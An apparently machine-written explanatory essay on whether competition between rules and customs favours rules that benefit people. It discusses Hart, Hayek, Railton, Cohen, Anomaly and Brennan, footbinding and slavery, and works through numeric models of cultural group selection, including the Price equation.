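# Does competition between rules favour rules that are good for people?

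## What it means for rules to be selected

Rules are selected when their effects determine which laws and customs last and spread and which disappear. The idea resembles Charles Darwin's natural selection and Adam Smith's account of markets, in which people who pursue their own gain often serve others without meaning to. Economists, anthropologists, philosophers and legal scholars have used it to explain why societies have the rules they do, but they disagree about whether the surviving rules tend to be good for people.

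The argument that competition favours rules that are good for people relies on people reacting when a rule hurts them. Suppose a village headman may seize any family's harvest. Families hide grain, quarrel with his men, move to the next valley, or refuse to fight for him when raiders come. The village becomes poorer and weaker, and eventually either the villagers drop the rule or the village fails and the rule disappears with it. A neighbouring village that lets families keep most of what they grow has fewer of these troubles. After enough generations, the surviving rules should be tolerably good, even though nobody planned them. The economist Friedrich Hayek built the best-known modern defence of inherited rules on a similar idea.

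In *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law* (2014), Anomaly and Brennan describe a common argument that as people try out various rules, those that lower welfare disappear over time and the better ones remain. They think this happens sometimes but not always. They use Adam Smith's phrase "invisible hand" only for unplanned processes that leave people better off, and call the harmful kind an "invisible fist".

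### The basic terms

A rule is a shared standard of conduct, written or unwritten, and breaking it brings a penalty or disapproval. A speed limit is a rule, and so is the understanding that guests do not arrive for dinner an hour early.

A norm is an unwritten rule that members of a group enforce on one another. If someone jumps a queue, for example, the people behind will glare and may say something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people comply with a norm when they believe both that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to. If they stop believing this, the norm can collapse. The entry gives the example of an honest community that a large group of thieves moves into. Residents stop expecting honesty from one another, and then they see no reason to be honest themselves. Honesty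 would still be as useful as before, so good rules can disappear as well as bad ones.

A convention is a pattern each person follows because the others do. Eating and sleeping are shared habits but not conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out, whereas Americans drive on the right by convention and could just as well have settled on the left. The philosopher David Lewis modelled such cases in 1969 as a game, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates. Two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. A is no better than B, so the players only need to choose the same one.

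A driver who expects everyone else to keep right needs no further reason to keep right. Cooperation is harder, because a person who expects everyone else to cooperate may do best by cheating. This temptation is typical of a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not contributing but all lose if nobody contributes. Washing-up in a shared flat is a mild example. Anomaly and Brennan describe a more serious one, a village whose members leave animal carcasses lying about. The smell, predators and disease hurt everybody, but each villager leaves his own carcass where it is because he bears only a fraction of the harm it does and would have to do all the work of clearing it.

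They stay because the situation is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their conduct alone. Traffic on the right is an equilibrium too, and a harmless one. A group can have several, some better than others. Suppose the villagers agree to clear up and only the method is open. Anomaly and Brennan give two of them, Odin and Thor, a choice of three methods, with invented payoffs:

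| Both men | Odin gets | Thor gets |
|---|---|---|
| carry the remains away | 25 | 30 |
| bury them | 35 | 30 |
| burn them | 20 | 25 |

If the two men choose different methods, neither gets more than 20. All three rows are equilibria, including burning, even though both men would be better off if they both buried. Once burning is the custom, a man who starts to bury while the other still burns drops to 10.

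Selection requires that rules differ, that some last longer or spread more than others, and that this difference is due to the rules' effects. For example, one chess club collects its dues every January, while another lets members pay when they feel like it, cannot cover the rent and closes. This is selection because the second club's rule led to its closure. If the second club had closed because lightning burned down its hall, the January rule would still have lasted longer, but by luck.

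### Four ways for a rule to lose

A rule can lose out through four selection channels, and they reward different things.

One way rules are selected is through defeat, when one group conquers, absorbs or drives out another and the losers' rules disappear. This favours rules that help a group win wars by increasing its numbers, arms, obedience or ability to raise money quickly. Some of these rules also treat people decently, since people with a stake in a place may fight harder for it. But many don't, and a rule that sends every boy to a barracks at the age of seven may do very well under this kind of selection.

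Rules can spread without violence when people move to a place with better rules, or stay put and imitate it. Migration favours the rules movers want, so far as they can judge them from a distance, and does not reflect the preferences of people who cannot move, such as a serf or a wife with no money of her own. Copying favours the rules of groups that are visibly successful. Those groups may be happy, or just rich or feared, and their imitators may copy rules that did not cause the success. Anthropologists group defeat, migration and copying together as cultural group selection, in which socially learned traits spread because the groups that have them outlast or absorb other groups, or because other groups copy them.

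People under a rule can challenge it from below by disobeying, protesting, suing or revolting. Such challenges can be quiet. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray animals by their own norms. As Anomaly and Brennan recount, the ranchers ignored the statutes on the subject or did not know they existed. Challenge from below favours rules that are tolerable to people capable of making trouble. It also favours rules that are backed by an effective police force or that people have stopped questioning, since either of these prevents challenges.

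The departure of mobile firms is the most recent of the four to matter much. A company that dislikes a country's rules can move, or threaten to, and the government may change the rules to keep it. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory competition, a term they also use for competition for capital and residents. It rewards governments for providing what owners of mobile businesses value, which includes low taxes and little paperwork but also honest courts and good roads. The interests of workers and neighbours who cannot move count only as far as the firm needs those people.

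### Surviving, helping the group, helping everyone

Welfare is how well people's lives go. When people call a rule "successful", they often switch between three claims: that it has survived, that it benefits the group that has it, and that it benefits everyone it affects.

Footbinding survived for about 1,000 years in China. Anomaly and Brennan follow the political scientist Gerry Mackie's reconstruction, in which it began as a way for imperial masters to keep enslaved women faithful, since a woman with broken feet cannot go far. It then spread to ordinary households, where it improved a daughter's chances of marriage. A mother who hated the practice still had a reason to bind her daughter's feet, because otherwise the girl might find no husband. Anomaly and Brennan add that the daughters of families who refused were likely to leave fewer descendants. Selection therefore protected the harmful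 norm, because refusal had trouble spreading.

Even the theory that competition between groups made human beings cooperative allows that a group may stay at a bad equilibrium indefinitely. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, summarises the theory as holding that social learning, together with rewards and punishment, can stabilise any group behaviour, cooperative or not. On this theory, it takes competition between groups to weed out the bad equilibria.

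A rule can also persist after it stops being useful. Anomaly and Brennan suggest that religious bans on pork and shellfish once protected people from parasites and food poisoning. They see no health benefit in the bans today, but the bans continue on religious grounds.

A rule that benefits a group can still harm people outside it and people not yet born. In another of Anomaly and Brennan's examples, people upstream catch all the desirable fish and then flood the river with their waste. This may be the best arrangement available to the upstream group, and they will see no reason to change it from their own experience. The harm falls on people downstream, and it affects the polluters only if those people can fight, sue or otherwise put pressure on them. People not yet born can do none of these things, which is why Anomaly and Brennan doubt that norms alone will preserve antibiotics or the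 climate.

The others belong to the group but differ from most of its members. A strict religious community may run more smoothly because everyone conforms, at least for a while, but an atheist or gay member may lose a job or a family as a result. Average welfare can rise while a few people's lives go very badly. Darwin's theory doesn't help here, because biological fitness, as Anomaly and Brennan stress, measures surviving offspring, and a well-adapted animal need not be happy.

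### One pair of rules, opposite fates

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and each person produces 10 units of goods. Under rule A, each person consumes 9 units and puts 1 into arms. Under rule B, each person consumes 6 units and puts 4 into arms. Welfare here means consumption only.

Suppose the groups go to war and the larger stock of arms wins. B's people bring 400 units of arms against 100 and impose their rule, and everyone ends up consuming 6 units. The conquered lose 3 units each, and the conquerors, who were already at 6, gain nothing. Total consumption falls from 1,500 units to 1,200. Rule B now covers twice as many people but has made none of them better off. If the victors can also plunder, they gain something at the losers' expense, but that doesn't show that their rule is better for people.

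If war is ruled out and the border is open, B's people move to A, where they can each consume 9. Total consumption rises to 1,800, and nobody is left living under rule B. Both rules are the same as before, and the only difference is that selection now happens through migration instead of war.

In practice the channels operate together, and then timing matters. Suppose people can move from B to A before a war starts. If *m* people move, A's side has 100 + *m* units of arms and B's side has 4 × (100 − *m*). The two sides are equal at 160 units each when *m* is 60, so A's side is stronger only if more than 60 people move before the fighting starts. B's rulers can foresee this too, and they may find it easier to guard the border than to adopt a better rule.

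B's people can see their neighbours living on 9 and may demand a lower levy from below, unless their rulers persuade them that the arms keep them safe. The rulers may be right. If a third group stood ready to leave anyone it conquered with 2 units, the people under B would have reason to be glad of their 400 units of arms. The two groups would do best if both kept rule A, since they would then be evenly matched and everyone would consume 9. But they face the same dilemma as the flatmates with the washing-up, because each group could gain security, or a conquest, by arming while the other did not.

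Mobile firms choosing between a levy of 1 unit in 10 under A and 4 in 10 under B would go to A, as residents would. But the two groups could disagree if a third rule, C, took 3 units from each person to provide clean water that each resident values at 5. Life under C is worth 12 to a resident (7 units of consumption plus the water), against 9 under A. A firm that has no use for the water would still choose A, because its levy is 1 rather than 3.

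### What would count as evidence

To test whether competition favours good rules, a researcher needs a measure of welfare that does not depend on whether the rules survived, such as infant deaths, diet, income, or the choices people make when they are free to choose. If "good" just means "has lasted", the claim is true by definition. The measure also has to cover people outside the group who are affected by its rules, or it will only show that rules help the groups that have them.

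A survey of existing customs may find that most work tolerably well, but without comparing them to abandoned rules, nobody can tell whether competition removed the worse rules or removed rules at random. The best evidence would come from tracking rival rules from the start and predicting which would lose.

It also matters why a good rule exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms warns against inferring from a norm's presence alone that it exists to serve some social function. Anomaly and Brennan, drawing on Jeremy Bentham, argue that a group's need for a good rule is not enough to supply one, just as hunger is not enough to supply bread. Supporters of the claim that competition favours good rules have to show that people reacted to the harm a rule did, and that their reaction ended the rule. They also have to show that the good rules which remain were not deliberately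 repaired. Smith argues that individuals and groups appear to evaluate and redesign their norms in their own interest rather than adopt them unquestioningly. A rule may therefore work well because people with the power to fix it did so, whereas the argument from competition was supposed to explain good rules without relying on such people.

Harmful rules that persist even though people know they are harmful would be evidence against the claim. Corruption may be an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri observes that corruption can bring a society close to collapse without leading to an overhaul.

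How strongly a rule's survival suggests that it is good depends on how much more often good rules survive than bad ones. Suppose there are 100 good rules and 100 bad ones. If 60 of the good rules and 30 of the bad ones last a century, two thirds of the survivors are good, and age is a fair reason to think a rule is good. If 60 of each kind last, half the survivors are good, the same share as at the start. If the contest resembles the war between A and B, so that 30 good rules and 60 bad ones last, two thirds of the survivors are bad. The survivors are equally old in all three cases, so their age alone doesn't show which case applies.

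## Philosophical arguments that lasting rules serve the people under them

Old rules would tend to be good ones if rules that harm people broke down sooner than rules that help them. Philosophers have proposed several reasons why this might happen. H. L. A. Hart argued that no society can hold together unless it protects at least some of its members. Friedrich Hayek argued that groups with better rules outgrow the rest. Peter Railton and Joshua Cohen argued that people whose interests a society ignores resist, and that this can change its rules.

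### Rules that no society can do without

Hart, a British legal philosopher, made his case in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). His first premise is that most people want to go on living. Older philosophers of natural law assumed much more. Aristotle thought the human good included cultivating the intellect, and Aquinas thought it included knowing God. Hart wanted a premise few would dispute, so he kept only survival and treated it as something people happen to want, not as a purpose that nature sets for them.

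He then adds five facts about people and the world they live in. People can injure and kill one another, so they need rules against violence. In an earlier article, Hart (1958) imagined people who could not be hurt because they had shells like giant land crabs, and who drew their food from the air. They would have no pressing need for rules against violence or theft. People are also roughly equal, in that nobody is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help. Even the strong therefore do better under a compromise in which everyone holds back.

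People need rules and are able to keep them because they are neither angels nor devils ready to destroy others at any cost to themselves. Food, clothing and shelter are scarce, so a society needs some form of property, though not necessarily private property. A farmer cannot raise a crop if anyone may trample the field or carry off the harvest. Once people specialise, they also have to trade, and they need binding promises because they often give something now for something later. Most people can see that they gain from such rules, but people differ in foresight and willpower, and some will cheat when they can. Except in very small communities, people would be foolish to keep obeying if nobody punished the cheats.

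Hart argues from these facts that if rules left out violence, property and promises, they would do nothing for people's survival, and people would have no reason to obey them willingly. A government can force some people to obey only if enough others cooperate voluntarily, so without these basic protections the whole system would fail. Hart calls this a "natural necessity", by which he means that legal systems need the protections for as long as people and their surroundings remain roughly as they are, even though the protections are not part of the meaning of the word "law".

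The argument is hard to fault, but it sets a minimum standard that even cruel societies meet if they last, so it cannot be used to tell a better society from a worse one. Hart did not think it could go much further, because beyond survival people want too many different and conflicting things. He also distinguished people's reasons for keeping such rules from the causes that make rules appear or disappear, and left the causes to psychology and sociology. Selection plays a part in only one step of his argument, the claim that a system with too few willing supporters collapses.

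That step leaves a large gap, because a system needs enough willing supporters, not everyone's support. Hart acknowledges that a society must protect some of its members to last, but not all, and he cites slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. The masters can respect one another's lives and property while using their joint strength to hold down everybody else. The subject group may even be larger, if the masters have better weapons and discipline and their victims cannot organise. In the 1958 article, Hart allowed that a system could satisfy his minimum and still deny all protection to "a vast rightless slave population". It would fall short only if it protected nobody, not even the slave owners.

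Rough equality does not prevent this, because it holds only between individuals, and a hundred armed men who trust one another are much stronger than a hundred unarmed strangers. Hart thought that courts, officials and legislatures make the danger worse. These institutions bring an immense gain by making a society's rules clearer and easier to change, but they also let whoever controls them oppress people whose support they can do without, to a greater extent than is possible in a simple society run by custom. Hart thought that a system run for a dominant group may become steadily more repressive and less stable, with upheaval always possible, but nothing in his argument implies that it must fall.

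### Groups that outgrow their rivals

In Hart's argument, people can see what the basic rules are for. Hayek's theory covers many more rules and does not require anyone to understand them. Steele (1987), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, quotes its central idea that people first adopted many practices for other reasons, "or even purely accidentally", and that these practices lasted because they helped the groups that had them prevail over others.

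According to the theory, groups live by different rules, some of which happen to help large numbers of people, most of them strangers, work and trade together. Groups with such rules become richer and more numerous, and they displace or absorb the others. The surviving rules are therefore the ones that helped groups grow.

Suppose the elders of a village forbid stealing from strangers because they mistakenly believe that theft angers the river god. Merchants learn that their goods are safe there and start to bring salt and iron. The village prospers because of the rule, and its neighbours adopt its customs, including the belief in the river god.

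*The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* explains that, for Hayek, human instincts suit the small groups in which people once lived, while larger societies depend on rules that people learned later and may not understand. Anomaly and Brennan quote his view that the experiments of many generations may embody more experience than any one man possesses. This gives reformers a reason to be cautious about abolishing a rule that seems to have no purpose, since they may discover its purpose afterwards.

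But success in Hayek's sense is a poor guide to welfare. A group succeeds when it grows in numbers and wealth and maintains an order in which many people can coordinate, whether or not they are happy. Suppose two grots start with 1,000 people each. In the first, every couple raises two children, who live comfortably. In the second, every couple raises four, who often go hungry. After three generations, the youngest generation numbers 1,000 in the first group and 8,000 in the second. The second group's rules now cover eight in nine of these people because its couples had more children, not because the rules made anyone's life better. Someone who cares about the total amount of welfare might still prefer this outcome, if the hungry lives are worth living.

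Other critics doubt that the process works at all. Steele measures the theory against the preconditions of Darwinian selection and finds it "scarcely tenable". To compete as organisms do, groups need clear boundaries and must keep their different rules long enough for those rules to affect which groups survive. But actual groups constantly trade, intermarry and borrow one another's customs.

Steele also thinks that Hayek overlooked a third way in which a society could have acquired its institutions. Hayek considered two: somebody designed them for a purpose, or they survived because the groups that had them prevailed. Steele finds the third in David Hume, Adam Ferguson and the economist Carl Menger, all of whom Hayek had claimed as forerunners. Menger's account of money illustrates how institutions can grow without being designed and without one group prevailing over another. A trader accepts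 silver he has no use for because he expects others to accept it from him. Other traders see that this works and do the same, until everyone uses silver. If most rules spread this way, their quality depends on how well individuals can judge what benefits them, and people with few choices will have little influence on the result.

Some critics also see a contradiction in Hayek's work, since he usually explained social order by what individuals do, whereas in this theory groups compete. *Hayek's twin ideas* proposes that the two approaches are compatible because the rules individuals follow produce an overall order, which in turn affects those rules. Zywicki (2000), in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?*, defends the theory by drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who had revived the idea that natural selection can act on groups. Zywicki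 argues that much of their case applies equally to culture. More recent defenders think Hayek was ahead of his time, citing new evidence of human altruism and newer theories of cultural group selection.

These replies may successfully defend the mechanism, but they do not change which rules it favours. Whitman's *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* is more cautious. It distinguishes Hayek's view from that of Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. Whitman argues that, to the extent that cultural evolution resembles biological evolution, it will also produce inefficient results. This is sensible, but it makes Hayek's theory a much weaker defence of old rules. On this view, people should consider an inherited rule's merits before abolishing it, but the rule may still turn out to be bad.

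### Discontent as feedback

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) aims to show that facts about right and wrong can help explain events. He defines the morally right arrangement as the one people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally, a standard he calls "social rationality". His argument starts with the people whom a rule harms.

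Railton uses a roof that collapses under snow to show how a standard can help explain an event. Someone says that the roof ought to have had thicker rafters. This "ought" helps explain the collapse, because heavy snow brings down roofs that fall short of the standard and leaves the others standing. In Railton's theory, discontent has a similar effect on societies, though much less reliably.

The argument is that a society creates a potential for unrest when it heavily discounts the interests of some group. When circumstances allow, members of the group lose morale, stop respecting authority or rebel. They and their allies press for rules that take more account of them. If they succeed, the rules come closer to counting everyone's interests. Over time, this should create some pressure towards rules that serve more of the people they affect.

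This mechanism can start even when nobody thinks the society is unjust. Railton imagines a society that neglects some of its members, although all of them believe it to be just. Morale may sink and authority may weaken well before anyone's opinion changes. Even rebels often do not want a new order. Railton notes that long-suffering people often act only when someone threatens a customary entitlement, and that such a conservative revolt may still help to produce new institutions. His examples of the mechanism include rebellions against the feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. He adds that it does not depend on democracy, since people have won concessions in very hierarchical societies too.

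He qualifies the argument heavily. Upbringing or lack of experience may keep people from wanting what would benefit them. They may be too scattered or weak to act together, or face overwhelming repression. Action becomes more likely when the repression weakens, or when people gain resources or chances to organise, or simply stop believing that change is impossible. An unjust society may also do well economically, at least under some conditions, by extracting more labour from some people at less cost.

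Railton claims at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree, and only if outside events do not interfere. In other circumstances he expects the opposite, even in the long run. His example is plantation slavery in the Americas, which appeared late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years.

Railton expects the mechanism to work best where people have similar interests, where almost anyone can harm almost anyone else, where the benefits of restraint are obvious, and where one person's good behaviour encourages others. He thinks the clearest cases are prohibitions on aggression, theft and breaking promises, which Hart had already derived from his five facts. Railton expects slower and less stable progress on slavery, authoritarian government, caste and the inequality of men and women. His argument is therefore weakest for the subject groups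 that Hart's argument leaves out.

Railton does find some support in history. Moral rules have widened from covering the tribe to covering the nation, and much modern moral argument extends them to the whole species. People also increasingly justify moral rules by their effects on human interests instead of by divine command or a code of honour. But Railton calls his accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded", and he acknowledges that expanding states often subjugated the people they took in. Broad trends like these could have many causes, so they cannot show how much of the change came from discontent among people the rules had harmed.

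Some philosophers object that such explanations do not need moral facts. A historian can explain a peasant revolt by hunger, humiliation and a chance to organise, without adding that the landlord was in the wrong. This is a serious objection to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, but selection can still favour rules that are good for people. If harmful rules provoke resistance, and the resistance leads to better rules, people benefit whether or not there are moral facts.

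A bigger problem for the hope that discontent will produce good rules is that people's ability to cause trouble may have little to do with how much they have at stake. Suppose a bridge would save each of 20,000 villagers a day's walk every month but put 200 ferrymen out of work. The ferrymen know one another and could stop all crossings tomorrow, while the villagers live far apart and most have never heard of the plan. If the ferrymen strike and the authorities drop the bridge, discontent will have changed policy without bringing it closer to counting everyone equally. Railton accepts that his mechanism can exclude some interests while it brings others in.

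Children and future generations cannot mobilise. Railton replies that other people may come to identify with them and adopt their interests. This does happen, and laws against cruelty to animals suggest that concern can extend beyond humans. But this protection depends on other people's sympathy, so it does not cover groups that cannot mobilise and that nobody powerful cares about.

Critics also ask how a moral fact could affect society. According to Zhuang (2025), Railton holds that a value can explain our experience only if it exists independently of our opinions and can affect what we think and do. Zhuang discusses what is good for an individual, where the feedback is fairly direct. For example, someone who works through every night will soon feel the effects. Railton says that societies learn less reliably than individuals, partly because inequalities between people distort the feedback.

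Rottschaefer (2012) argues that a modest form of moral realism helps to explain ethical progress. He responds to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who sees ethics as a human project whose basic function is to remedy failures of altruism. Rottschaefer accepts without argument Kitcher's account of how ethics developed and his judgement that the changes were progress, so anyone who doubts that history will need other evidence that moral facts helped cause the changes.

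### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

Slavery is a hard case for both Hart and Railton because it lasted so long while denying its victims almost everything. Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, examines slavery's injustice as a cause of its end. The essay belongs to the same debate as Railton's article, since Cohen wrote the first draft for a symposium on moral realism in 1986, the year Railton's article appeared.

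The claim that injustice helped to end slavery can mean three things. Slavery may have ended because people came to believe it was unjust. In that case their beliefs caused the change, and false beliefs can do that too. Or it may have ended because slaves suffered and resisted, which is Railton's feedback again and can be described without the word "justice". Or the injustice itself may have been a cause. This third claim is stronger, and it needs an argument that connects what was wrong with slavery to what made it hard to maintain.

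Such an argument could begin with slavery, which denied people things that everyone has strong reason to want, such as control over their own bodies, work and family life. This is a large part of what makes slavery unjust. People who lack these things will run away, work slowly or revolt when they can, so the owners have to pay for guards and patrols, which puts their society at a disadvantage against societies without these costs. If all of this is true, slavery was fragile for some of the same reasons that it was unjust.

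The most doubtful step is the claim that an institution's injustice makes it harder to maintain. Two islands might have equally brutal slavery, but one has forested mountains where runaways can live and the other is flat and bare. If slavery collapses only on the first island, the mountains can explain the difference, but the injustice cannot, because it was the same on both. Injustice may still be part of the explanation for the collapse, since few people would have fled to the mountains to escape decent treatment. On this reading, injustice makes an institution vulnerable, and other things determine whether and when it falls.

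The costs also have to fall on someone who can change the rule. If slave owners control the government, they can make all taxpayers fund the patrols and keep the profits for themselves. Slavery might then make the society as a whole poorer while enriching the people who decide whether to keep it. Competition with other societies could eventually threaten the owners, but only if the rivals were strong enough and did not keep slaves.

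In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown took the story of how slavery became unacceptable as a sign that moral progress is far from inevitable. Slavery's injustice may still have contributed to its abolition, but Brown's view conflicts with the idea that an unjust institution is bound to fall if people wait long enough. Historical evidence is needed to determine how much resistance, cost and moral conviction each contributed to abolition.

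### Customs that trap nearly everyone

Slave owners at least profited from slavery, but some customs persist even though they harm nearly everyone who follows them. Anomaly and Brennan accept that many norms work as an invisible hand, but they class these customs as cases of the invisible fist. Their standard example of the fist, though not a custom, is the use of hairspray in California in the 1980s, which unintentionally damaged the ozone layer and so raised the risk of skin cancer in Queensland.

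A norm trap occurs when a better norm is available but the difficulty of switching keeps people from adopting it. Competition for status can have similar effects. People dye their hair, wear high heels and pay for cosmetic surgery to look younger or more attractive than others. If everybody does it, the ranking may stay much the same, but everyone has spent the money. Hayek's measure of success would not reflect this, because a group can keep growing richer while its members spend more and more of their wealth on such contests.

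Norm traps are also a problem for Railton, because they show that discontent is sometimes not enough to change a norm. A Chinese mother who hated footbinding had no master to rebel against, only other families in the same position.

Anomaly and Brennan follow Gerry Mackie's account of how footbinding ended. Reformers founded societies that taught people the advantages of natural feet, and told them that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet and that China was losing face. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because a family that stopped on its own risked its daughter's chances of marrying, while families that pledged together could supply husbands for one another's daughters. Once enough families had joined, the old norm disappeared. This was a deliberate repair, since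 the reformers had worked out what kept the custom in place and set out to remove it.

Robert Ellickson, who studied the cattle ranchers of Shasta County, argues that norms in close-knit groups tend over time to lead people to use scarce resources efficiently. Anomaly and Brennan do not think this is a plausible reason to prefer norms to laws in general. They expect norms to work better in small groups than in large ones. Norms may also develop too slowly to deal with an emergency such as an epidemic.

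A bad norm does not always justify a new law. Legislators make compromises to win votes, judges and police officers have biases, and people find ways around laws they dislike. Anomaly and Brennan report that legislation has had little effect on female genital mutilation in Africa, and they think pledges like those against footbinding are more likely to work. They advise comparing a bad norm with the law that would actually replace it, not with an ideal law.

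Anomaly and Brennan also warn against judging a norm only by how well it suits people's circumstances. Where women have little access to education or property, paying a dowry so that a daughter can marry into a richer family may be her parents' best choice. The custom could then be an efficient response to an unfair situation. Anomaly and Brennan suggest that women may gain more from laws that secure their property rights and control over their own bodies than from waiting for marriage customs to improve by themselves.

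## Models of competition between groups

If people who keep a rule do worse than neighbours who ignore it, one would expect the rule to die out in every group that has it. Hayek thought that groups with useful rules make up for this by outgrowing the others. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out whether these groups grow fast enough, which depends on how much the rule's followers lose and how much groups differ.

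### How a costly rule can spread

In a hypothetical example, two villages of 100 people each live off irrigation canals and have a rule that everyone spends some days each year clearing them. In the upper village 80% of people follow the rule, and in the lower village 20% do. Clear canals feed everybody, so each person's growth factor (the number of people who replace them in the next generation) is 1 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the village's share of followers. Followers lose 0.1 of this because of the days they give up. Children do as their parents did.

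| | Upper village | Lower village | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Others at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Growth factor of followers | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
| Growth factor of others | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Followers a generation later | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| Others a generation later | 28 | 88 | 116 |
| Share of followers a generation later | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The share of followers falls in both villages, from 80% to 78.8% in the upper village and from 20% to 18.5% in the lower. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51.7%, because the upper village, where most of them live, grows by 32% and the lower village by only 8%.

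In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. *Cultural group selection for group-enthusiast physicists* derives the version for a population that consists of groups. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E[Cov(w, f)]

On the left, Δp̄ is the change in the overall share of followers and w̄ is the average growth factor of the whole population. Cov(W, p) is the covariance between a group's average growth factor W and its share of followers p, and it is positive when groups with more followers grow faster. Within a group, w is one person's growth factor, and f is 1 for a follower and 0 for anyone else. Cov(w, f) is negative when followers do worse than others in their group. E is the average over groups. A rule that puts followers at a disadvantage within their groups still spreads when the advantage of groups with many followers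 outweighs that disadvantage. This version assumes that nobody changes their habits for other reasons.

In the example, the villages' growth factors of 1.32 and 1.08 each differ from the average of 1.2 by 0.12, and their shares of followers each differ from the average of 0.5 by 0.3. The covariance between villages is therefore 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. Within each village it is −0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.016. The sum is 0.020, and dividing by the average growth factor gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the overall share of followers.

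If both villages start with 50% followers, they grow equally fast, so the covariance between them is zero and only the loss within villages remains. The rule does as much good as before, since the two villages together still grow to 240 people, but the overall share of followers falls to 47.9%.

Even the rise in the first case is temporary. If the villages stay apart, the overall share of followers peaks at about 59% after eight generations and then declines, because their share keeps falling in the upper village, where most people now live. A rule that puts its followers at a disadvantage within their group can last only if something renews the differences between groups or stops the share of followers from falling within them.

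The equation contains only growth rates, so it gives the same result wherever the growth came from. Clearing the canals produced food, and without any followers neither village would have grown. The rule could instead be to raid the other village. Without raids, each village would grow to 120 people, but the upper village has more raiders and ends up with enough of the lower village's grain to feed 12. The villages again end up with 132 and 108 people. If raiders lose as much by raiding as the canal workers lost by digging, their share also rises to 51.7%. But the total is 240 people whether anyone raids or not, so the raiding rule spreads by taking food from others without producing any.

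### Punishment and conformity

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson developed the best-known models of how groups stay different. In 1992 they showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. According to Smith, this requires everyone in the group to punish people who break the rule and those who fail to punish.

Ten villagers might have a rule that everyone wears an iron hat on feast days, which causes each wearer 2 units of discomfort. If a man comes bareheaded, each of the other nine does him 1 unit of damage, so he avoids 2 units of discomfort but suffers 9 of damage. A villager who refuses to help punish him gets the same punishment. Everyone therefore wears the hat, and the villagers hardly ever have to punish anyone. The rule is stable whether or not iron hats are useful, and a rule about clearing canals would be exactly as stable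 if it were equally burdensome.

Punishment can easily explain why even useless rules last, but only if people are willing to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good. People who cooperate but don't punish get the same benefits without the burden of punishing, and if enough people do this, punishment disappears and cooperation collapses. Their solution relies on conformity, the tendency to copy whatever most people do. Where nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, there is almost nobody to punish, so people gain very little by leaving the punishing to others. Even a weak tendency to follow the majority can then keep people punishing.

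*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses competition between groups to explain why people punish shirkers even when doing so leaves them worse off. A man who clears canals gives up the same number of days however many others help, but a man who punishes shirkers loses less as shirkers become rarer. When few people shirk, punishers are therefore at only a slight disadvantage, and fairly weak competition between groups can make up for it.

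Conformity might also preserve a rule that nobody enforces. Smith recounts an example from Richerson and Boyd in which people migrate between a religious group whose members help one another and a non-religious group whose members don't. Free riders in the religious group do better than believers, but newcomers adopt whatever most people around them do, so the two groups stay different and the religious group outcompetes the other. But the evidence that people conform in this way is weak. In the experiments Smith reviews, people tended to copy whoever earned the most, which often reduced cooperation because the highest earners were the most selfish.

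### Competition among stable rules

Chance, imitation and punishment can thus leave neighbouring groups at different equilibria, some much better for their members than others. Competition then takes place between groups whose rules are already stable. *Transmission coupling mechanisms* argues that the usual criticisms of group selection do not apply to this process. Those criticisms concern behaviour that leaves the individual worse off, such as clearing the canals in the first example, where the rule tends to lose followers within each village. At an equilibrium, a person who breaks the local rule does worse than the neighbours, so competition between groups does not have to make up for such losses.

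Smith quotes Boyd's later prediction that "norms maintained by self-interest will tend to be group beneficial". The prediction does not require people to be altruists. It is close to the claim that competition favours good rules, but it concerns only benefits to the group that has the rule, and these may include success in war.

Members of a defeated group need not die. *Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds the 2003 simulation by Boyd and colleagues, notes that they can disband and join the winners. But if rules spread only when groups break up, the rate at which groups break up limits how fast rules can spread. Anthropologists have tried to measure that rate.

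Copying can be much quicker. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson assume that people imitate successful individuals in neighbouring groups as well as in their own. As a simple example, suppose that when two villagers meet, each earns 3 if both keep a new rule, 2 if both keep the old one, and nothing if they differ. If a share *q* of the village keeps the new rule, these people earn 3*q* on average and the others earn 2(1 − *q*). These averages are equal when *q* is 40%. Below that, the new rule dies out, so an isolated village would stay with the old rule indefinitely. But villagers who can see their neighbours in the next village earning 3 may copy them. Once this brings the new rule above 40%, the remaining villagers gain by switching too.

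The blog post *Boyd and Richerson's group selection* asks whether this process is group selection, since the rule seems to need an individual advantage to spread inside the new group. In the game above, the rule does give individuals an advantage, but only after enough people have copied their neighbours. Whether or not it counts as group selection, the process can improve a group's rules without destroying the group. A village can also take one useful rule from each of several neighbours, whereas a conqueror is likely to impose good and bad rules together.

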